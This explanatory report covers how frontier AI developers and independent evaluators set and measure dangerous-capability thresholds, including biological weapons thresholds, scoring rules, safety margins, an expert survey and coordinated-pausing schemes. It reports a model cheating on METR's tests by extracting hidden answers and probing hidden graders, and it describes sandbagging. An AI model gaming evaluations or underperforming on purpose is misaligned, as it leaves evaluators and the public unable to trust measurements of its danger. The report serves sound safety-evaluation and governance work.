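# Independent evaluators and the setting of shared AI danger thresholds

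## What a danger threshold is and who the outside evaluators are

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, test those models for abilities that could contribute to very large harms, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Several of them, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks, which are policies that list dangerous abilities and set out what the company will do when a model acquires one. The companies wrote these policies themselves, and much of the testing still happens in-house, as Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported in November 2026. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House document pledging to have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices, according to NPR's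 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. It is less settled whether outsiders should also help decide where to set the danger thresholds and whether a model has crossed one.

A dangerous-capability threshold is the level of a harmful ability at which a developer has said it will act. The indicator is the measurement that testers use to judge whether a model has reached the threshold, such as a score on a set of virology questions. The cut-off is the indicator value that counts as reaching the threshold. The response is what the developer must do once a model reaches the threshold, such as adding safeguards, disclosing the result, delaying release or pausing development. A developer can set all three in advance or leave some to judgement at the time.

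### One threshold from its wording to its safeguards

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a threshold, called CB-1, for existing kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and deploy them, if the weapons have serious potential for catastrophic damage. The policy fixes no cut-off, and Anthropic wrote in it that it could not yet specify in detail which evaluations would determine whether a model had passed a threshold.

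The indicators appear in the system card, the report the company publishes with each new model. For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran three kinds of automated test relevant to CB-1. It tested several snapshots of the model and a version stripped of its safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the most the model could do.

| Test | Mark for "notable capability" | Claude Opus 5 |
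|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks on acquiring, designing and synthesising a virus | Score above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions that include images | Average score of human experts, 0.221 | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA fragments that evade the screening done by gene-synthesis companies | Lower level of concern: evasion for all 10 pathogens on at least one screening method | 7 of 10 |

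These marks flag results that deserve attention, but they are not cut-offs for CB-1. At least one no longer separates recent models, because Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 had each scored at least twice the expert average on the image questions. Anthropic found it difficult to say with full confidence whether Opus 5 passed the threshold, but treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities because it was broadly more capable than earlier models that the company had already treated that way.

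In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, described this kind of reasoning as a relative capability assessment, in which testers infer a new model's danger by comparing it with an older one. The Forum also described two methods that assess danger more directly. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check for a particular skill, such as laboratory technique, whose absence experts believe holds novices back. In a threat simulation, novices attempt a simulated version of a large part of the attack, some with the model and some without, and testers compare their success. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants on Opus 5, reasoning that the model did not go beyond what Mythos 5 could already do.

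Anthropic responded with safeguards it already had in place. Automated filters screen use of the model in real time, and only vetted users can get exemptions. The company also pays people who find ways around the safeguards, gathers intelligence on threats, and maintains security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that it was also treating its newer Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 models as having CB-1 capabilities.

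Anthropic thinks that when the safeguards for a threshold are already in place, it matters less whether a model has precisely crossed it. That is reasonable for CB-1, where a mistaken "yes" causes legitimate biologists some inconvenience. It would be much harder to defend for a threshold that requires a developer to halt development, because a mistaken "yes" would be very expensive and the developer would have every reason to contest the measurement.

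### Capability and risk

CB-1 is a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do. A risk threshold concerns how likely a harm is and how large it would be. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK's AI Security Institute defined capability thresholds as specific, testable abilities that indicate potentially severe risks and should trigger action. The institute also wanted risk thresholds, and called a comprehensive set of both the gold standard for decisions about developing and releasing models.

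An example with invented figures shows how risk can change while a model's capabilities stay the same. Suppose that ten people a year would try to use a model for a biological attack, that one in a hundred of them would get past the safeguards, and that one in ten of those would then succeed. The expected number of attacks per year is 10 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.01, or one in a century. If the developer makes the safeguards ten times harder to defeat, the figure falls to one in a thousand years, although the model is no less capable. A capability test mainly helps estimate the last factor, the chance that someone who gets past the safeguards will succeed. Estimating how many people would try is a job for criminologists and intelligence services, because questioning the model can't reveal that number.

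In September 2026, Anthropic released a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (*System Card*, 2026). Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Both forms have the same underlying capability, but the risk from a given user may differ between them.

Published frameworks rely mostly on capability thresholds and describe risk in words. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It sets no maximum probability for these harms, but requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic judged that its safeguards made catastrophic risk in the CB-1 category "low but still not negligible". Risk judgements can also change for reasons unrelated to capability thresholds.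 In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act in unintended ways from very low to low, because incidents during cybersecurity testing had made it less certain about their behaviour.

The distinction matters for outside evaluators because the two kinds of threshold require different knowledge. A virologist can say whether a model's advice would work. But neither a virologist nor a software company has special authority on how small a chance of a mass-casualty attack is acceptable, given the benefits of releasing the model.

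### A company's own threshold and a shared one

A shared threshold, in the strict sense, is one that several developers accept with the same wording, test and consequence. Anthropic and OpenAI have thresholds that are similar, but not shared in this sense. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, the "High" level for biology and chemistry covers a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold also concerns people with basic training and known weapons, but it has no baseline year and covers deploying a weapon as well as creating one.

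The choice of baseline year can change whether a model is judged to have crossed a danger threshold. Freely available tools improve, so a model might add a lot to what a novice could do in 2021 but little to what the same novice could do today. Two companies that tested the same model against these two baselines could reach different conclusions without either making an error.

Their responses differ more at the next level up, which for both companies concerns novel weapons. OpenAI's framework called for halting further development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting the most worrying threats.

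A company can also revise its own threshold without any other developer's agreement. According to its version log, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May 2026 and its threshold for automated research in July, in both cases to track the threat more closely. Those changes may well have been improvements. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose such changes and the board approves them.

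Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits unconditionally only to its own plan. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That is a reason to have shared thresholds, which a planned industry standards body might eventually write. It is also why no company has much reason to adopt a strict threshold by itself.

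### The kinds of outsider

An outside evaluator is, at a minimum, an organisation that the developer does not own or run. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, goes further. It asks that evaluators working inside companies keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with frontier developers and take no payment that depends on their findings. Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide.

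Research organisations, many of them non-profit, do much of the specialist testing. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies how far AI systems can act on their own. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that METR's testing of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models was consistent with one of the company's own risk conclusions. Apollo Research looks for deceptive behaviour in models. In November 2026 it became one of four "embedded assessors" at OpenAI, outside evaluators with continuing access inside the company (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). SecureBio, which specialises in biology, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

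Commercial testers build and run tests for a fee or under contract. Scale AI, for example, worked with the US government's testing institute to produce a test of 600 chemistry questions with possible harmful uses, and ran about 30 frontier models through it, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Auditors check a firm's claims and conduct against a written standard. In October 2026, the British Standards Institution began offering a certificate for firms that manage the risks of an AI product in line with two published frameworks, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. That scheme covers ordinary product assurance. An auditor could not certify a model against CB-1 in the same way, because nobody has yet written down which test results count as crossing it.

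Government institutes test some models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute evaluates models before and after release, and can draw on national-security knowledge that private groups lack. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Public bodies also hire outside experts. The European Commission's AI Office has engaged a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop tests and carry out assessments of cyber risk, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

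Civil-society measurers are campaign groups, academics and non-profits that publish their own measurements or ratings, usually based on public material. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers on whether they had run a controlled trial of how much a model helps people plan a biological attack. It listed one trial, by Anthropic, and none for the other six developers. In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Such a comparison can reveal gaps in what companies publish, but it would miss a trial that a company kept private.

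### Four jobs an outsider might do

An outside evaluator might help set the threshold, run the measurement, verify the company's own measurement, or help decide the response. It can do any one of these jobs without the others, and people who argue about "independent evaluation" often mean different jobs.

Setting a threshold means choosing its wording, its indicator and its cut-off. The UK institute has begun work on defining in advance which evaluation results it would count as above each threshold. At OpenAI, outside experts, industry bodies and the US government may give feedback on which capabilities create a severe risk, and an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the account of the danger from which each threshold follows. Less visibly, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science influenced the indicator Anthropic uses by helping to develop its virology tasks, while Anthropic chose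 the wording of CB-1 and the marks for notable capability. The dispute over who should set thresholds is about legitimacy, because a threshold reflects a judgement about how much danger the public should bear, and technical skill alone does not entitle anyone to make that judgement.

The evaluators' most familiar job is running the measurement. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, with OpenAI's filters on biological content switched off, and found that it exceeded every expert score on tests of biological knowledge. Results on longer practical tasks were strong but less conclusive. Disagreements about measurement are mostly over time, access and elicitation, which is the effort testers put into drawing out a model's best performance. A hurried test can make a dangerous model look harmless, and the UK institute has acknowledged that its own methods fell far short of showing the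 most a determined user could get from a model.

A verifier checks work the company has already done. In September 2026 a group called MCNAIR used only public evidence to review Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* concluded that the finding depended mostly on exercises in which people worked with the model and found its judgement and technical guidance inadequate. A reviewer with private access could check more, but anyone who checks only the company's reasoning will miss flaws in tests that the company ran badly but described accurately. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's procedures, but that review does not assess the substance of its risk decisions. Disputes about verification concern the verifier's independence and its freedom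 to publish its findings. The UK institute considered the science too young for any evaluator to certify a model as safe.

Companies have kept the job of deciding the response most firmly to themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. They also need explicit approval from the board and a separate oversight trust when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks competitors already pose. An outsider with a vote at this stage could delay a product worth billions, so the dispute is over who has authority and who is accountable if the decision is wrong in either direction. Anthropic has conceded part of the case for such a vote, writing in its policy that its industry-wide recommendations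 would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers and determined which safety arguments were adequate.

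## How a threshold is built, and which choices outsiders could make

Building a dangerous-capability threshold takes eight steps. Someone picks a harm scenario, describes the dangerous capability, chooses a test, decides how hard to push the model during the test, sets a scoring rule, fixes a cut-off, adds a safety margin for the time between tests, and attaches a response. Companies publish a lot about the scenario, the description and the response. They publish much less about the steps in between, although those steps determine whether a model counts as dangerous. For example, the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that the framework does not discuss the details of OpenAI's capability tests.

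### The harm scenario and its wording

A harm scenario describes who might do damage with a model's help, by what route and on what scale. OpenAI sets thresholds only for capabilities that meet five criteria. The capability must be measurable, and there must be a plausible way for it to cause harm. The harm must be severe, must not have been achievable with the tools available in about 2021, and must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

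These criteria keep some dangers off the list before any testing. OpenAI treats help with nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, which has no threshold yet. It plans to consult the US government about this category because much of the relevant information is secret. When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it also removed persuasion, choosing to handle it through rules on how people may use its products.

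People outside the companies hold much of the knowledge needed for this step. The AI Security Institute has found that detailed modelling of a risk often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers usually work out their scenarios with specialists in the relevant field, using historical data and forecasts of model capabilities. The developer, though, probably knows best what its own next model will be able to do.

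The wording turns the scenario into a statement of what a model can do, for whom, and compared with what. Specialists can say whether the ability matters, but the choice of comparison determines who can check whether a model has it. For example, OpenAI's High level for AI self-improvement is an effect equivalent to "giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", relative to those researchers' position in 2024. A model reaches the Critical level if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. An outside evaluator would need OpenAI's internal records to check the speed of progress, and another developer adopting the wording would have to substitute its own staff and 2024 baseline for OpenAI's.

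Even after a threshold's wording is settled, someone has to interpret it. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can, without human intervention, build working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. In September 2026 OpenAI decided that its Astra model met this level. In *Path to Astra*, the company said that the model could, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This description omits the severity levels and the reference to critical systems. OpenAI may have intended no difference, but somebody had to decide that the test results met the definition. An outside security specialist could have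 made that decision from the same results.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic would have to reconcile

OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological and chemical thresholds are the most natural candidates for sharing, because both companies distinguish known weapons from novel ones. Their lower levels, OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1, compare as follows.

| Element | OpenAI, High | Anthropic, CB-1 |
|---|---|---|
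| Who receives the help | A "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds |
| How much help | Meaningful, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Significant, with no baseline year |
| What the help achieves | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | Making or obtaining a weapon, and deploying it |
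| How severe the result | No minimum in the wording itself, though the framework as a whole concerns thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Serious potential for catastrophic damage |

Read literally, the two thresholds differ on deployment, so a model could reach one without the other. A model that helped a novice make a known agent, but not spread it, could reach High without reaching CB-1. The reverse could happen if a model helped someone steal an agent and release it. A biosecurity specialist could advise on which of these tasks holds attackers back most. The two companies would also have to decide whether a group that pools its skills counts as a novice, since several people with basic training in different fields may manage what none could alone.

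The baseline year also becomes harder to test against as search engines and software change. To measure how much a model helps compared with the tools of 2021, a tester would ideally compare people who use the model with people limited to what was available that year. An evaluator who has to recruit those participants is well placed to judge whether a proposed wording is testable.

A model can meet OpenAI's upper threshold, Critical, in two ways. It can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, comparable to a new agent in the US Centers for Disease Control's most serious class, or it can be connected to laboratory equipment and complete the production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic's equivalent, CB-2, concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. A system that could make a known, regulated pathogen on its own would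 therefore be Critical at OpenAI but would seem to fall under Anthropic's lower threshold. To share an upper threshold, the companies would have to decide whether fully automated production of a known weapon is dangerous enough to include.

OpenAI and Anthropic would need a separate agreement on chemistry. OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses those tests as indicators for the whole category, including chemistry. If Anthropic wanted a separate chemistry test, the two companies could use the same threshold wording and still reach different judgments about a model that was strong in chemistry but weak in biology. They would also have to agree on a single consequence for crossing the threshold, because their responses at the upper level differ so much.

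The thresholds could be merged by counting a model as dangerous if it met either company's wording. This would avoid choosing between them, but the resulting threshold would be stricter than either company has accepted. The wording is also likely to change. OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It already has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models subject to the European Union's AI Act, and it acknowledges there that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. If one company needs two definitions, several companies are unlikely to agree on one unless someone is responsible for maintaining the text.

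### Choosing the test and drawing out the model's best work

Because nobody can safely test the real harm, the AI Security Institute uses substitute tasks and asks specialists to check that success on them would matter in a real attack. If the scenario involves an inexperienced attacker, the institute suggests prompts that reflect that inexperience, possibly taken from recorded conversations between novices and AI systems. It has also found that a model's performance can vary greatly from one part of cybersecurity to another, so a developer that tested only one kind of cyber task could honestly report a low score for a dangerous model.

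Cost favours quick tests. The institute divides its tests into tiers, so that a worrying result from a cheap test triggers a more expensive one. Automated tests take a few days to run and one or two weeks to check and report, while a full exercise with expert testers or human participants can take several weeks. This approach fails if a cheap test misses something, because the institute then never runs the deeper test. The institute treats the reliability of its cheaper tiers as an open scientific question and warns against making strong claims from automated results alone.

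Independent evaluators may know more than developers about this step, especially when they specialise in one kind of harm and have tested models from several companies. But designing a dependable test takes both, because the developer knows what went into the training data and so whether the model may have seen the answers.

In elicitation, testers have to judge how determined the attacker in the scenario would be. They can rewrite prompts, train the model further on similar tasks, break through its safeguards, or surround it with software that lets it search the internet and check its own work. Testers can understate a model's ability by trying too little. They can also inflate its score by practising on the tasks they later use for scoring, so the AI Security Institute keeps practice and scoring tasks separate. A model might also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging.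 For that case, OpenAI proposes either using an elicitation method that overcomes this or making a conservative estimate of the most the model could have done.

The developer usually knows best how to run its own model, and it can share some of that knowledge. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it received a setup guide for OpenAI's Codex software, written for outside assessors, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. Outsiders may know more about how attackers behave, and they have less reason to stop once a test produces a reassuring result. The two sides could agree before the test begins on how much effort is enough.

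### How the scoring rule can decide the answer

METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on scoring. METR summarises a model's ability with a time horizon, the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate. Length here means how long a skilled person would need, not how long the model runs, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*.

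GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it submitted code designed to reveal the hidden tests used to grade it.

Suppose several developers had agreed to treat a 40-hour time horizon as dangerous. No developer has adopted this threshold. The last column of the table compares each of METR's estimates with it.

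| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Over the invented 40-hour line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Yes |

The model and the tasks are the same in every row, so the scoring rule alone determines whether the model is over the threshold. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

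Each rule has some merit. If the concern is whether a model can do long engineering projects, a stolen answer is little evidence that it can, so counting it as a failure makes sense. If the concern is whether a model can break into computer systems, stealing the answer demonstrates skill, although the time horizon is a poor measure of that skill. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, so that rule is less neutral than it sounds. Choosing well among these rules requires understanding both the statistics and the harm scenario.

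Whoever sets the threshold must also choose whether to compare it with the best estimate or with one end of the interval. Under METR's standard rule, the best estimate is far below 40 hours but the upper end of the interval is exactly 40, so a cautious rule that used the upper end would put the model at the threshold. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, the best estimate was above 40 hours but the lower end of the interval was 13, so a developer that demanded strong proof of danger could say that the model had not crossed the threshold. Developers that agreed on the 40-hour figure but left these details open could still reach different conclusions about the same model.

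Elicitation, an earlier step, also affects the score. METR thinks the rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions. Two evaluators could use the same tasks and scoring rule but get different results because one forbade shortcuts more clearly.

METR did judge that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, because other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. This was a reasonable judgement by an experienced evaluator, but METR did not reach it by comparing a measurement with a cut-off. The judgement also relied partly on OpenAI's own data, and OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information, though METR reported making no changes to its conclusions after the company's review.

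If the rule is set only after the results are known, everyone involved can see which rule gives the answer they want. An outside body could write the rule before testing starts, including how to treat cheating, which number to compare with the threshold, and when to void a test. Voiding the test may have been the right choice for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the developers would then also need to agree on what happens to a model that nobody has managed to measure.

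### The cut-off and the safety margin

The cut-off sets how much evidence of danger is enough. A low cut-off produces more false alarms, which mainly burden the developer and its customers, while a high one lets dangerous models through more often, which puts the public at risk. Statisticians can estimate how often each error would occur, but deciding how to balance them is a value judgment.

A cut-off based on human performance, such as the average expert score that Anthropic uses as a mark on its virology questions, depends on who the experts were and how they took the test. The AI Security Institute lists several decisions that affect such comparisons, including whether participants can use the internet, how much time they have and whether they have any incentive to do well. Tired experts without internet access would score lower, so a model would pass the cut-off sooner.

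The cut-off usually has to sit below the dangerous level, because models keep improving between tests and safeguards take time to install. If a developer tests every 92 days and needs 30 days to install safeguards after a bad result, a model that scores just under the cut-off could keep improving for up to 122 days before the safeguards work.

If the time horizon doubles at a steady rate, it grows over that delay by a factor of 2^(delay / doubling time). To stay below the danger line until the safeguards are ready, the developer has to divide the line by that factor, which gives the formula

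cut-off = danger line × 2^(−(test interval + time to install safeguards) / doubling time)

The result depends heavily on the doubling time, and several figures are defensible. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at about seven months (close to 207 days) for 2019 to 2025, and at 89 days for the period since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months, or about 122 days. With that last figure, the cut-off is exactly half the danger line, because the delay in the example happens to equal the doubling time.

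| Assumed doubling time | What the figure describes | Cut-off for a 40-hour danger line |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days | The trend from 2019 to 2025 | About 27 hours |
| 122 days | A later reading, from June 2026 | 20 hours |
| 89 days | The trend since 2024, as of January 2026 | About 15.5 hours |

Whoever picks the growth assumption affects where the cut-off falls. A model with an 18-hour horizon would be over the cut-off on the fastest assumption and under it on the other two, even if everyone agreed on the danger line, the test and the score. There is no purely technical way to choose. The long trend includes years of slower progress that may no longer be relevant, while the short one covers less time and could reflect a temporary burst of progress rather than a lasting change. METR also reduced its estimates for recent models by up to 20% in March 2026, after publishing the 89-day figure.

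The same formula can be used to calculate the effect of a wrong estimate. If the developer assumes a doubling time of 207 days when the true figure is 89, models would go from just under the 27-hour cut-off to the 40-hour danger line in about 52 days. The safeguards would be ready 70 days after that, when the horizon would be about 69 hours. If the developer instead assumes 89 days when the true figure is 207, the safeguards would be ready when the horizon was only about 23 hours, more than five months before it reached the danger line. The public bears most of the risk from the first mistake, while the developer bears most of the expense of the second.

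A developer that acts faster can have a higher cut-off. With the 89-day doubling time, halving the delay to 61 days would raise the cut-off from 15.5 hours to about 25. The developer has to supply the delay figure, because only it knows how quickly it can install safeguards, but an auditor could check the figure against past performance. The growth assumption is better left to outsiders, because a developer that wants to avoid crossing the cut-off has a reason to prefer a long doubling time. Outsiders have some stake too, since a commercial evaluator would earn more from frequent testing.

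The formula does not account for new models arriving in jumps, or for a change in training method that could break the trend. The tests are also limited. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Of the three cut-offs in the table, only the lowest falls within the reliable range, and the danger line is far above it. The tests would need longer tasks before anyone could confidently enforce a line set this way.

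Evaluators already reason about margins, though less formally. In its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and found no important changes in the model's design, training incentives or freedom to act. It concluded that the model was a low-risk, incremental improvement. METR had previously judged that further incremental development of an earlier model, GPT-5, was unlikely to create certain serious risks. That forecast could cover models developed between one evaluation and the next.

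OpenAI builds in a margin by acting when it cannot rule out a dangerous capability, rather than waiting for proof. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August 2026, announced that OpenAI could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on internal tests and expert assessments from the preceding few days. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and it paused work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. The firm finding that Astra was Critical came 25 days later. "Cannot rule out" is a sensible standard when tests are poor, but it has no number attached, so two companies with the same results could disagree about how much doubt is enough. OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and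 independent safety organisations to evaluate Astra's cyber capabilities before deployment, but it had already applied the standard itself.

The last part of a threshold to be written is the response to a model that crosses it. Engineers can say which safeguards are feasible, and outside specialists can try to break them, but deciding how much delay or expense a danger justifies requires authority as well as knowledge. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High threshold, and also during development for one that reaches Critical. Writing that rule in advance is separate from deciding what to do with a finished model that has crossed the threshold.

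### What experts think about who should set thresholds

The most direct evidence on whether outsiders should make these choices comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the OECD's AI policy programme, Oxford University and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They invited 379 people to take part in September and October 2024, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 researchers from outside it. The 166 respondents came from governments, universities, companies and civil society, although many skipped some questions. They rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

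Respondents agreed most strongly that outside actors should be able to verify thresholds (average 1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They also agreed that governments should be able to enforce thresholds (1.46) and that companies might play down risks to stay within them (1.44). The averages for who should set thresholds were as follows.

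| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society, affected people and others | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

Of all 98 statements, the least popular was that companies alone should set thresholds, which is close to current practice. But respondents favoured input from AI companies (1.12) nearly as much as from civil society (1.28), and support was highest for input from academic and research institutions (1.43). Support for input from the general public was weaker (0.66), and some participants doubted that people without technical knowledge could contribute much.

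Respondents agreed less about what a threshold should do. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development averaged 0.50, with some of the widest disagreement in the survey. Support rose to 0.83 when the statement specified that the company could not provide adequate safeguards. It reached 1.27 for red lines, which the researchers defined as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Western and Chinese scientists had drafted a list of red lines in March 2024. Respondents were also divided over thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Nearly a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical, so even people who favour shared thresholds may not want a figure like the 40 hours in the example.

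Private-sector respondents were less enthusiastic about some outside checks. They averaged 0.5 on whether a company should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, compared with 1.33 for everyone else. The gap is in the direction one would expect given companies' interests, but only about a fifth of the respondents who gave their sector were from the private sector, and the researchers cautioned that the sample was unbalanced.

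The survey is better evidence of what a well-informed group preferred in 2024 than of which arrangement would work. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, and they acknowledged that their questions may have suggested they were. The results also support having evaluators check whether models exceed thresholds more clearly than having them set the thresholds. Respondents favored verification by accredited third parties, with an average of 1.28, compared with 0.79 for the companies and 0.46 for auditors with or without accreditation. The statement about panels did not list evaluators as a separate group, so its popularity shows support for including outsiders in general, but not whether respondents wanted evaluators on the panels.

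## Industry schemes for common thresholds and the seats they give outsiders

Competing developers need some arrangement before they can all act on the same threshold. Researchers proposed two in 2023, when safety frameworks were just appearing, and companies have since proposed several more. Most give more detail on who would test models and audit companies than on where to set the threshold.

### Coordinated pausing

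*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme for when a developer discovers that its model is dangerous. That developer and its rivals would stop work on similar models until someone has analysed the danger and put precautions in place.

1. Testers evaluate frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, meaning that it shows a dangerous ability, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models.
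3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own work on similar models.
4. During the pause, the developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold.

Developers would also pause publication of related research and restrict access to models already on the market that resembled the one that failed. How much work stops depends on what counts as similar, which Alaga and Schuett left undefined. Two models might be alike in their design, size, training data or computing power. Alaga and Schuett also didn't propose a danger threshold. It would have to be high, because pausing is so disruptive, but not so high that it missed dangerous models. They suggested that the threshold for resuming might be stricter, with harder and more varied tests.

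Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, which give an auditor very different amounts of power.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells the other developers | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | The developer, by publishing the results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
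| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers, through penalties in a contract | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for every developer | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's recommendation |

Voluntary pausing is close to what companies already do. Its main weakness is that a developer can, intentionally or not, test its models in a way that keeps them below the danger threshold. A pausing agreement addresses this by having a third-party auditor run the tests, but the auditor has no say in what happens afterward. The developers monitor one another, and a company that would rather continue can break the contract and pay the penalty.

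Under the mutual auditor version, every developer signs an agreement with the same outside organisation. The auditor writes and updates the tests with input from the developers, warns all of them when a model fails, and gives permission to resume. This is the largest role for an outsider in any scheme that doesn't need a new law. Alaga and Schuett thought this version came close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what companies might accept. They expected that legal requirements would eventually be necessary, partly because a democratic government should be involved in decisions about serious threats to the public.

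Developers have good reason to hesitate before giving one auditor this much power, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars in revenue. In 2023, only ARC Evals, which later became METR, seemed able to do the job. If each developer hired its own auditor, the tests would be more varied, but somebody would have to make their danger thresholds equivalent. A company that was falling behind might also welcome a failed test, because the pause would give it time to catch up. The leading company could dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its competitors.

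A joint pause also makes false alarms more disruptive. Suppose that six developers each test four models a year, and that one test in 50 wrongly flags a harmless model. A developer acting alone would have at least one false alarm in about 8% of years (1 − 0.98^4 ≈ 0.08). If any failed test stops all six developers, the 24 tests each year raise that chance to about 38% (1 − 0.98^24 ≈ 0.38).

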